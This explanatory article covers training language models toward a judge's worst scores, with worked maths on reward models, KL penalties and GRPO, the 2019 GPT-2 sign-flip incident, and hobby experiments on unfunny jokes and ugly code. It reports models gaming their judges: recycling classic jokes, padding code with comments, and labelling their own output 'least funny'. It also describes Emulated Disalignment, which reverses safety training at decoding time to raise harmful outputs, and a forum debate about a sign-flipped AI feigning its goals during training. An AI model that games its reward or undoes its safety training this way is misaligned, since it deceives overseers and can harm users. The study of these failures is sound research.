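# Training language models to produce the outputs a judge rates worst, and what this shows about the judge

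## What does it mean to train a model towards a judge's worst score?

In the comments under a post on the forum LessWrong, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, one experimenter reports prompting the language model Qwen for the least funny joke it could produce. The experimenter also trained Qwen with a reward that was higher when a second language model rated the joke as less funny.

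Developers normally have a judge score a language model's outputs, then adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The judge's score stands in for a quality that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or humour, so the procedure is only as good as the match between the two. Training towards the worst score makes low-scoring outputs more likely instead. This shows what the judge puts at the bottom of its scale, and a person can then check whether those outputs belong there.

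### The policy and its judge

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens (the words and pieces of words from which it builds text). For a given prompt *x*, the model defines a probability distribution over outputs *y*, called the policy in reinforcement learning and written π(*y* | *x*). During training, the policy generates outputs, a judge gives each one a number, the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to raise the average reward. Text is an unusually simple case. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one prompt and one complete output normally make up the whole episode, and a single reward covers all the output's tokens.

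The judge can be a rule, such as a few lines of code that give 1 to the correct result of a sum with a known answer and 0 to anything else. Nobody has such a rule for humour or tact, so developers often judge those with a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train one. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and the network learns scores that reproduce those choices.

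The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give *P* = 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training lowers the loss −log *P* for the response people chose. The loss is about 0.13 when the network scores that response two points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores it two points lower, so most of the correction comes from pairs the network has ordered wrongly.

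The formula uses only the difference between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding 100 to every score changes no preference. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and a score of −9 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The formula also sets no minimum or maximum score. An inverted run trains towards low scores and a forward run, the usual kind, towards high ones, but with such a judge neither has a final score to reach.

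The other common kind of judge is an LLM judge, a general language model given grading instructions. Lambert reproduces a prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench in which the judge sees two answers, gives a short explanation, and then chooses A, B or a tie. With other prompts, the judge gives a numerical score, and the scale does have a minimum and a maximum. The first judge in the LessWrong post, for example, was GPT-4.1, instructed to rate how funny a joke was from 1 to 5. LLM judges are quick to set up because nobody has to collect preference pairs, but Lambert reports that they tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward model benchmarks.

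### The reference model and the KL penalty

A policy that climbs a score without restraint can leave ordinary language behind. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, say so of one of their own tasks, in which a classifier scored continuations of book excerpts for positive sentiment: with no constraint, the policy would end in incoherent text. Their remedy, which they took over from earlier work on dialogue, is now standard. They kept a copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charged the policy for moving away from it:

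$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the judge's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 1,000 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain output, that output loses 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69 points. This is called a KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

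Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty keeps the outputs varied, coherent and on topic, and keeps the policy near the range of text where the reward model is valid. The last reason is especially important for inverted runs. The first human comparisons all used samples from the starting model, so the reward model's scores for very different text are extrapolations. An inverted run flips the sign of *r* but leaves the penalty unchanged, so whether the bad text stays readable depends largely on the penalty's strength.

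### One step of GRPO, with numbers

The LessWrong post used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, to update the model's weights based on the scores. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the prediction.

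For example, a judge might score a group of four outputs for a joke prompt 7, 6, 3 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 6, so the deviations from it are 1, 0, −3 and 2. Their squares average 3.5, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 1.87. Each output's advantage, which measures its standing relative to the group, is its deviation divided by 1.87.

| Output | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage, forward run | Advantage, inverted run |
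|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −3 | −1.60 | 1.60 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 1.07 | −1.07 |

(The figure of 1.87 follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squares by the number of outputs. Some software divides by one less, which gives 2.16 and somewhat smaller advantages. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

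The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the basic version, every token of an output gets the same advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far one round can shift the probabilities.

Inverting the run means replacing each score with its negative or, on a scale from 1 to 10, with 11 minus the score. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The mean changes in the same way as the scores and the standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage switches sign. Joke C, which had the most negative advantage in the forward run, now has the most positive one.

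The policy learns only from outputs that it samples, though. The four jokes above almost certainly don't include the worst possible joke, and the update moves the policy towards the worst of the four. An inverted run starts from the reference model and moves towards lower scores, so it may never find kinds of bad output that the reference model almost never writes.

If all four outputs score 1, every deviation is zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the judge. The standard deviation is also zero, and *OR Else* includes a small constant in the formula to avoid dividing by it. *DeepSeekMath* puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward, so in that version the penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar problem in forward runs on hard reasoning problems, where most outputs are wrong,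 receive 0 and give little guidance. An inverted run on a bounded scale moves directly towards this state. Once a flat joke and a string of stray symbols both score 1, the reward favours neither, and any further change in the policy doesn't come from the judge's view of humour.

Groups that score just above the floor cause a subtler problem. Suppose the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The standard deviation is only 0.43, so an inverted run gives the three low outputs advantages of 0.58 and the remaining one −1.73. That last push is stronger than any in the table, but it comes from a one-point difference, which may well be noise in an LLM judge's scores. Lambert discusses this bias towards groups with little variation and a variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The largest push in this group would then be 0.75, compared with 3 for joke C.

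### Score against quality

So far "bad" has meant "low-scoring". An inverted run is meant to test whether bad outputs and low-scoring outputs are the same, so it helps to consider all four combinations of good or bad output and high or low score.

| | True quality high | True quality low |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's score high** | Judge is right | False positive (where reward hacking leads) |
| **Judge's score low** | False negative | Judge is right |

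The judge makes a false positive error when it gives a rambling joke a 9, and a false negative error when it gives a 2 to a dry joke that makes people laugh.

Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help no more than plainer ones, and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the threshold for "poor" at the performance of a base policy. In its traffic example, a reward for average speed leads autonomous vehicles to block a highway's on-ramps. The average rises because cars already on the highway move freely, but cars on the ramps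 stand still, and the true reward falls below that of typical human driving, the base policy here. For a language model, the natural base policy is the reference model, so "low quality" in the grid can mean worse than what the model wrote before training.

The columns of the grid need a separate gold measure that is more trusted than the judge and kept out of training. Human raters are the obvious choice, but their ratings are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues each picked the best of four texts, for sentiment and for one of their summarisation tasks, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Another reward model can also be the gold measure. Lambert describes an experiment that split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward for training and the other was used to check it. After about 150,000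 training samples, higher scores from the first model no longer came with higher scores from the second.

A forward run moves the policy into the top row of the grid, where outputs may be good or may be false positives. A rising score does not show which they are. An inverted run moves the policy into the bottom row, where it produces bad outputs and, if the judge underrates some good outputs, those as well. A score-inflating search targets only false positives, which are outputs that score highly but are bad by some independent measure. If an inverted run produces only bad outputs, that is some evidence that the judge's low scores are accurate. It does not test the high scores, so it does not test for reward hacking.

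The two directions are closer in theory than this suggests. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, meaning that the two never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Reversing both rankings preserves any such disagreement, so a judge that is hackable when its score is maximized is also hackable when its score is minimized. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, so any useful judge is hackable. But the definition covers every possible policy, while a training run reaches only a few, and a forward and an inverted run from the same reference model reach different ones.

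### Asking for bad output and rewarding it

The joke experiment combined a prompt for bad output with a reward for bad output. With a prompt alone, a model asked for the "least funny joke" writes the kind of text that its earlier training connects with that phrase, perhaps a deliberate anti-joke, and the judge has no influence on the result. A reward changes the model's weights and moves it towards whatever the judge scores low, even if the prompt asks for a good joke.

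Using both helps in practice because the prompt puts bad jokes into the sampled groups from the first step, so the policy does not have to find them by chance. But it also makes the result harder to interpret, because the prompt alone might account for a dull final joke.

The judge's instructions involve a similar choice. One can ask how funny a joke is and reverse the score, or ask how unfunny it is. Reversing the score exactly reverses the ranking, but changing the question may not, because an LLM judge could give a puzzling joke 4 out of 10 for both funniness and unfunniness. Christian and colleagues found that reward models are also sensitive to how a prompt is framed. The judge in the joke experiment seems to have been asked to rate unfunniness directly. A cleaner design would use the same model and judge to compare training on reversed scores, with a plain request for a joke, against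 requesting the least funny joke without training.

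## Why does a flipped reward sometimes give gibberish and sometimes fluent bad text?

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally carried out an inverted run while fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. One task was to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy tone. Each excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long, and GPT-2 added 24 more. They trained the reward model on the choices of human labellers, who picked the best of four continuations at a time.

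The labellers also had to treat any continuation with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not choose it, even if its attitude was positive. Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured negative sentiment. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

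"Maximally bad" means bad by the labellers' rule. Sexually explicit text isn't an obvious case of negative sentiment, and a reward model trained without that rule might have given something else the lowest score. The labellers also didn't need to rate such text low. An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but in the published version they only picked one of four continuations. Training the reward model lowers the scores of the other three, so a kind of text that is never picked ends up with a very low score.

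Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, could have prevented the problem by letting any labeller stop the training. This makes sense if labellers were reading the policy's new outputs during the run, as they did in some of the project's experiments. In those experiments, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the sample, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

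Both accounts of the bug are one paragraph long and give no sample outputs, scores or KL values. The people responsible for the bug reported it themselves, so there is good evidence that it happened, but it was only one unplanned run. Working through the signs helps explain why it gave fluent text.

### Flipping the score, the penalty or both

With ρ for the reference model and *K* for the log ratio log(π/ρ), the reward with its KL penalty is

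$$R = r - \beta K$$

There are two signs to get wrong, which gives four possible rewards.

| Reward in training | Signs flipped | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| *r* − β*K* | None | High-scoring text close to the reference model's |
| −*r* + β*K* | Both | Low-scoring text that the reference model would hardly ever write |
| −*r* − β*K* | Score only | Low-scoring text close to the reference model's |
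| *r* + β*K* | Penalty only | High-scoring text that the reference model would hardly ever write |

Multiplying all of *R* by −1 gives −*r* + β*K*, which turns the penalty for leaving natural language into a bonus. The average of *K* over the policy's outputs is a convex function of the policy, so the reward is highest at an extreme, where the policy writes the same output *y* every time. The reward is then −*r*(*y*) + β log(1/ρ(*y*)), so the best output is a text with a low score and a tiny probability under the reference model.

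The bonus can be much larger than the score. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the reference model gave every string of 24 tokens the same probability, a policy that always wrote the same one would have a *K* of 24 × ln 50,257, or about 260. Many strings are even less likely than that. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's original code, gives 0.15 as the starting value of β for the sentiment task. The bonus would then be about 39 points, while the reward model's scores for ordinary text have a standard deviation of 1, so whether a text is cheerful or gloomy would hardly affect the total reward.

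Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted β during their sentiment runs, raising it by up to 2% per update when the KL divergence was above its target. Raising β pulls the policy back if the KL term is a penalty, but pushes it further away if the term is a bonus. In the bonus case, 100 updates at 2% would make β about seven times as large.

Flipping the sign of only the reward *r* gives −*r* − β*K*, the objective of the usual inverted run, in which the penalty β*K* still pushes the policy toward ordinary sentences. The penalty matters just as much in forward runs. Without it, the sentiment policy answered quite different excerpts with the same string of repeated words, which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

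### Two errors that may have cancelled out

The table seems at first to contradict Ziegler and colleagues' account of the incident. They write that the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping both should give gibberish, but their model's output stayed close to natural language.

The most likely explanation is that the penalty was flipped twice. One error would have multiplied all of *R* by −1, giving −*r* + β*K*, and another would have reversed the sign of the KL term, giving −*r* − β*K*. The score would then have the opposite sign, but the penalty would have its original one. This is an inference, but it fits the wording well. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, *but* that the same bug also flipped the penalty. Flipping the reward would have that effect if "reward" means all of *R*, but not if it means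 *r* alone, and the "but" makes sense only if the extra flip kept the text coherent.

The released code can't settle the matter, because it trains properly and so doesn't show what the faulty version looked like. Hugging Face ran it and closely matched its learning curves. Their reproduction does show how easy it is to get this sign wrong. Its worked example has a score of 0.4 and three tokens with log ratios of −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, which add up to 0.261. Hugging Face calls the KL term a penalty but adds β times the log ratios to the score. With β at 0.15, adding gives 0.44, while subtracting, as a penalty requires, gives 0.36. The explanation is presumably just missing a minus sign.

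The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes the KL term as a positive quantity that the program subtracts from the score. Other code could store it as a negative number and add it. Someone who changes how the term is stored but forgets to change the operation, or the reverse, flips the sign of the KL term. A quick test at the start of training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the policy and the reference model are still identical and *K* is zero.

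Popular versions of the story are simpler. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, by the forum user Writer, introduces a video about a single flipped minus sign. If the two errors on the penalty cancelled, a single flip fairly describes the net effect, but not the bug that Ziegler and colleagues report.

### Where an inverted run ends up

With the penalty intact, one can calculate the best possible policy for an inverted run. For a given prompt, the policy maximises

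$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[-r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

Since −*r* equals β log *e*^(−*r*/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator isn't yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, *Z*, gives a distribution π\*, and the expression becomes

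$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

*Z* doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore π\*, which is proportional to ρ·exp(−*r*/β). Ziegler and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a forward run, ρ·exp(*r*/β).

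Each output starts with its probability under the reference model. Every point it scores below another output multiplies its weight relative to that output by *e*^(1/β). That factor is 1.6 when β is 2, 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Suppose the reference model can respond to a request for a joke in just four ways. The last three columns give the probability of each response after an ideal inverted run.

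| Output | Reference probability | Score | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good joke | 0.60 | 7 | 22.2% | 0.02% | about 0 |
| Flat joke | 0.38 | 4 | 62.9% | 4.4% | about 0 |
| Offensive text | 0.0199 | 1 | 14.8% | 92.2% | 0.9% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 99.1% |

The same judge and the same reversed score can produce dull jokes, offensive text or gibberish, depending only on the penalty strength β. Dull jokes are the most common output when β is between about 1.02 and 6.6, offensive text between about 0.19 and 1.02, and gibberish below that. Above about 6.6, the penalty is so strong that good jokes remain the most common, even though the judge rates them highest.

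Gibberish dominates the outputs here because the judge scores it one point lower than offensive text. If both scored 1, offensive text would stay 199 times as likely as gibberish at every value of β, and gibberish would make up only 0.5% of the outputs at β = 0.1. So a run ends in gibberish only if the penalty is weak and the judge ranks gibberish below readable bad text. A reward model trained only on readable text has to extrapolate to produce that ranking.

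Ziegler and colleagues' settings make the 2019 result less surprising. Their sentiment runs aimed for a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a policy writes only one kind of text, and the reference model writes that kind with probability *p*, the divergence is at least ln(1/*p*). A limit of 10 nats therefore prevents the policy from writing only a kind of text that the reference model produces less than once in about 22,000 samples. The reference model had been fine-tuned on books, and sexually explicit passages are surely more common in fiction than that, while strings of random tokens are much rarer. The limit also allows a large shift from the reference model, which may be why the policy went beyond gloomy sentences. All this assumes that the faulty run had the usual target, which neither account confirms.

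Developers now tend to use weaker KL penalties. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice is a small fixed β (0.05 in the training package open-instruct), and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term. But β values from different projects aren't directly comparable, since multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten.

A real run may also stop far short of its optimum. On a smaller version of GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by *e*^(*r*/β). After two million training samples, their policies were still significantly below this estimate, though longer training mostly closed the gap. In the joke example, a policy that starts from the reference model and samples four outputs per prompt would at first produce gibberish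 on about one prompt in 2,500 and offensive text on about one in 13. Even at β = 0.1, it would therefore probably become offensive long before it became incoherent. So a readable result after a short run is weak evidence that the judge ranks readable bad text lowest.

### Inversion without training

The simplest way to get low-scoring text is to sample *n* outputs from the reference model and keep the one with the lowest score. No weights change, so the reference model wrote every output selected this way. In the joke example, the worst of four outputs is a flat joke 79% of the time and offensive text 8%. The worst of 100 is offensive text 86% of the time, and the worst of 10,000 is gibberish 63% of the time.

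A larger *n* thus works much like a smaller β, except that picking the worst of *n* can make an output at most *n* times as likely as it was under the reference model. This method is a useful first check on a judge because it takes little compute, its outputs can't be far from ordinary text, and the training algorithm can't be the cause of any odd rankings it reveals. But it can miss the judge's worst mistakes, which may involve text that the reference model would take millions of samples to produce.

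*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses no separate judge. It compares a base model with a version that its developers have trained to be safe. If the safe version gives a response much more probability than the base model does, safety training must have favoured that response, so the log of the ratio of the two probabilities can serve as a safety score. This score comes from taking the formula for the optimal policy of a forward run and solving it for *r*. On a set of harmful requests, the score was consistently higher for safe responses than for harmful ones.

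The optimum of an inverted run on that score depends only on the probabilities the two models assign. Combining the models' predictions during generation can therefore imitate the run without training either model. The formula is exact for complete responses but only approximate when applied token by token, as it has to be in practice.

Zhou and colleagues tested this method on four pairs of models and three sets of user requests, and it gave the highest rate of harmful responses in 43 of 48 comparisons. They also prompted the base model to behave maliciously, which accounts for part of the effect, and they measured the prompt's contribution separately. For the Llama-2 pair, the average harmful rate was 21.3% with the prompt alone and 37.0% with the inversion added. The method needs the models' full token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it mainly applies to models whose weights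 are public.

In further experiments with synthetic set-ups, stronger safety training led to more harm once it was reversed. We would expect this from the formula, because if a score separates good outputs from bad ones more sharply, its negative also picks out the bad ones more sharply.

### Could a sign error be catastrophic?

The GPT-2 incident prompted an online discussion about much more powerful systems. One participant worried that a system with an accurate picture of human values and a flipped sign would aim for the worst outcome people can imagine, which could be worse than extinction. Such scenarios had seemed to need an absurd coincidence, but the incident showed that a sign error could happen at a leading laboratory.

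One participant replied that a system would still pursue the exact opposite of human values only by coincidence, because its description of those values would have to be correct and everything else about it would have to work except for the one sign. If the description is poor, its opposite is just another poor goal, which may be dangerous but not in this way. The same participant thought that GPT-2's output was far from maximally bad, and that a program-writing system with a reversed reward would mostly write useless code.

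The 2019 run supports the objection about accuracy. The policy found the kind of text that one instruction told labellers to rate lowest, which is far from the worst text a person could imagine. But the objection weakens as judges improve. Outside language, Urbina and colleagues (2022) reversed the toxicity part of a drug-discovery system's score, and within hours the system had proposed a large number of highly toxic molecules.

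Another participant argued that people would notice the problem and switch the system off. The participant estimated a chance of under one in a million that a system that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the negative of the intended goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. It would most likely fail to learn anything, as had happened many times when the participant made this mistake. The participant said the estimate would not apply to a system that already knew a great deal and then received a goal as code, but seriously doubted that AI would develop that way.

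The GPT-2 case doesn't fit either picture neatly. The model had learned language before the faulty training began, and it quickly learned the reversed goal while still writing fluently. The participant cited the case as an example of a model being switched off in time, but the researchers discovered the problem only after the run had ended. The error was obvious as soon as anyone looked, though, and the model could only write 24 tokens of text.

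People also disagreed about whether a more capable system could hide such an error. One commenter suggested that it might pretend to have the intended goal during training. The reply was that deception takes time to learn, so the reversed goal would show before the system could conceal it. That argument is much stronger for a system that starts from nothing than for one that has already learned from human writing, which often describes deception.

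The person who raised the worry lowered their estimate from roughly one in 3,000 to one in 30,000, and still found that too high for an outcome this bad. Another participant thought the remedy would take little effort, perhaps an extra hour reading the code. The more sceptical participant expected sign errors to happen again but do little damage, and feared that emphasising them would mainly convince machine learning researchers that concerns about AI risk are crazy.

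## What have models produced when they were rewarded for low scores?

Apart from the accident with GPT-2, the publicly described inverted runs are small, and several are hobby projects. Their judges were a language model that rated jokes, a set of rules for code, and language models that chose between pairs of inputs. Readers can disagree with a judge about a joke, and a computer can check whether a program runs. A model's preferences have no such outside check, so researchers have to compare the results of several ways of measuring them.

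### The run for the funniest joke

The main experiment in the LessWrong post was a forward run. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO updated Qwen's weights. When GPT-4.1 only had to rate how funny a joke was from 1 to 5, Qwen soon did little but repeat classic jokes. The rating question didn't require jokes to be new, so repeating old ones was a safe way to score well.

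The experimenter then wrote a longer rubric that also gave points for originality. The scores rose, and Qwen began writing absurd jokes. It often added a "bonus joke" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship in its bonus got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality. The highest total in this run was 20, for a joke that the experimenter found much less funny than GPT-4.1 rated it.

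Originality seemed to count for too much, so under the next rubric the judge rated only how funny the joke was, taking originality into account. No joke got more than 9 out of 10, and one of the two that tied for first was about a timeshare in hell. The experimenter was worried by how highly GPT-4.1 rated jokes about the devil scamming people, so they restarted the training from an earlier checkpoint. A few hours later they had the joke that the post presents as the winner. It starts with a cat and a laser pointer and goes on to wizardry, portals to a "Realm of Snacks", mice that form a union and an accidental LinkedIn message.

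Qwen's prompt never asked for absurdity, so the experimenter concluded that Qwen had learned what GPT-4.1 rewards. That is probably true of the style, but the subjects may have another source, because GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already samples. One commenter suspected that Qwen simply tends to write about hell and cats.

Several commenters tried to fix the judge by changing its prompt. One asked Claude 3.7 about the winning joke, and it gave the joke 6 out of 10 with a muddled explanation of why it was funny. When the same commenter told Claude to expect many jokes, some good and some bad, and to be completely honest about each, it gave the joke 3 out of 10 and listed its faults accurately. But when someone else tried the same approach, Claude called the joke disjointed and still gave it 7. In another attempt, none of the many prompts tried reliably brought OpenAI's models below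 7 or 8 for the jokes in the post, even when the models were explicitly told that non-sequiturs aren't funny. Showing the judge a few rated examples first seemed to help.

Another commenter proposed giving a joke a score of zero unless everything before its last sentence is pure setup. Given that rule, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a joke about someone who analyses wheat proteins and yeast lineages and then realises they were looking for their family history in a sourdough starter. The commenter could make no sense of the joke, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke of all time on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Google's Gemini rated it only slightly below.

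The sourdough joke also counts against another suggestion in the thread, to average the scores of three different judges. Averaging removes errors that the judges make independently, but here judges from three companies made much the same error. This evidence is all anecdotal, and the only gold measure is the taste of a few forum users. Still, those users agree well enough that the forward run probably ended in false positives.

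### The run for the least funny joke

The experimenter also reported the inverted run with Qwen in the comments. The leading joke at that point was readable. The narrator tells his dog that it's a terrible listener, and the dog wags its tail and answers, "I'm not a dog person." The experimenter found this funnier than the jokes in the post.

If other people agreed, the judge would have the top and bottom of its scale reversed. It may have underrated the dog joke, which would be a false negative, or overrated the winners of the forward run. The comments on the cat joke already support the second explanation. In that case, the dog joke could be as weak as its score implies and still be funnier than a confused joke about snack portals. A better test of the low scores would compare the dog joke with jokes that the judge puts in the middle of its scale. If people preferred the dog joke to those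 too, the judge would have underrated it.

Qwen also introduced the joke as the least funny one it had, and added a note that it was a non-joke and a non-sequitur that literally nobody would laugh at. If the judge read the whole output, it also read Qwen's statements that the joke was unfunny, which was the verdict Qwen was rewarded for.

The same problem is much worse in the other output from the comments, which the experimenter got using Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning instead of Qwen. The joke opens with an ordinary question about why the coffee bean failed at prom. The answer is a few broken words, then one short cluster of unusual phonetic symbols repeated over and over, then a row of capital As. o4-mini gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness.

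The explanation below the symbols describes a different joke. According to the explanation, the joke is unfunny because it has a predictable "knock, knock" structure and a stale punchline, "To get to the other side", which people have supposedly used millions of times. It ends with the claim that this is the most commonly cited "least funny joke" in humour studies. So the 10 may be a response to the gibberish, the description of a worn-out joke, or just the label "least funny".

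Scoring altered versions of the output would separate these possibilities without any new training.

| Text sent to o4-mini | What a score near 10 would mean |
|---|---|
| The question and the symbols, with no explanation | The gibberish is enough |
| The explanation alone, without its claims to be the least funny joke | The description of a stale joke is enough |
| A well-liked joke followed by the full explanation | The explanation outweighs the joke |
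| A well-liked joke under the heading "least funny joke" | The label outweighs the joke |
| The symbols with a note that calls them a popular joke | The gibberish outweighs the note |

Each version would need several ratings, because an LLM judge doesn't always give the same text the same score. If only the versions with symbols scored near 10, the judge would have made no obvious mistake, since most people would also call a page of repeated symbols unfunny. If the well-liked joke scored 10 because of its heading, a model could hack the reward just by adding that heading, and the run would have revealed almost nothing about how the judge rates jokes.

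The comment also gives o4-mini's rating without identifying the judge that supplied the reward when phi-4-reasoning was trained. If that judge was o4-mini, the 10 is just the result that training rewarded. If it was GPT-4.1, the 10 comes from a second judge and is slightly stronger evidence.

Both outputs are single examples that the experimenter chose because they scored best, so they don't show what the trained policies usually wrote. Language models sometimes repeat themselves without being rewarded for it, and the comment doesn't include the penalty strength β, which can determine whether a model writes gibberish or fluent bad text. The experimenter apparently did one run with each model and used no human raters. The reports are good evidence that such outputs can appear, but weak evidence about how GPT-4.1 or o4-mini judges humour.

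No one appears to have published a repeat of the inverted experiment with judges from 2026. The closest is *jokegen2 1t rl*, a run that rewarded high scores. It trained Kimi K2 Thinking, a far larger model from Moonshot AI, on grades from Qwen3-8B. Its rubric forbids signals of laughter, explanations, hedging and phrases typical of AI writing. Its developer expected that without this rule the model would add something like "lmao" and a skull emoji to every joke. A ban on explanations would also have removed most of the doubt about the phi-4-reasoning output.

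### Code that works but looks bad

One experimenter trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to write ugly code, using a rule-based score that is easier to inspect than an LLM judge's reasons. The task was FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards but replaces multiples of three with "Fizz", multiples of five with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The program had to be ugly and still work.

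One experiment treated a program's correctness and its ugliness separately. A computer can check whether a program prints the right output, but ugliness needs a proxy measure, such as a count of features that programmers dislike. The model exploited weaknesses in the proxy by padding programs with comments, adding a second block of code and writing gibberish, and the experimenter added penalties in response.

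In each of these exploits, the policy can change the score without touching the program that has to work. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so the policy can add any number of them without breaking anything. A second code block is also harmless if the test runs only one block while the rules for ugliness count both. A programmer who calls code ugly usually means something else, such as tangled logic or misleading names, and those would be harder for a small model to produce without introducing a bug.

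Every added penalty also changes the judge, so the final run tests the repaired rules. The exploits found along the way are more useful, because each one shows a particular gap in the rules. This is one small experiment on an exercise that a model will have seen many times in training, so it can't show how often such gaps appear in rules for larger programs.

### Inputs that a model ranks lowest

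*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 Center for AI Safety paper by Richard Ren and 19 colleagues, uses a language model's own preferences as the judge. It studies "functional wellbeing", the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. The paper takes no position on whether any model is conscious.

To measure preferences, the researchers placed two conversations in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They did this with 56 models, using images and audio clips as well as conversations. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a critical review of this and two related studies, describes how they turned the choices into scores. They used a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each item a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

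$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Help with coding has an average score of +0.70, and an attempted jailbreak has −1.63. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get around a model's safety training. If both scores had a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose the coding conversation about 95% of the time. The model's choices alone don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so the researchers used another technique to find the point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Jailbreaks scored lowest in their list of common interactions, below conversations with a user in crisis, at −1.34.

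The Center for AI Safety then searched for inputs at the two ends of this scale. It calls the inputs a model prefers most euphorics and those it prefers least dysphorics. Both come as text, images and soft prompts, which are learned vectors that take the place of words in a model's input. Only the text matches the inverted runs described so far, because the Center produced it with reinforcement learning. It made the images by gradient descent, adjusting the pixels directly without any policy that learns to write.

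*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the text method in more detail, because its researchers ask AI models to write code for the inverted version. The instructions are to train a small policy with GRPO and show each text it writes to the target model, next to a few reference items. The policy earns a reward when the target ranks the new text as its least preferred. A self-updating buffer keeps the search escalating, presumably because each new text must rank below the worst ones found so far.

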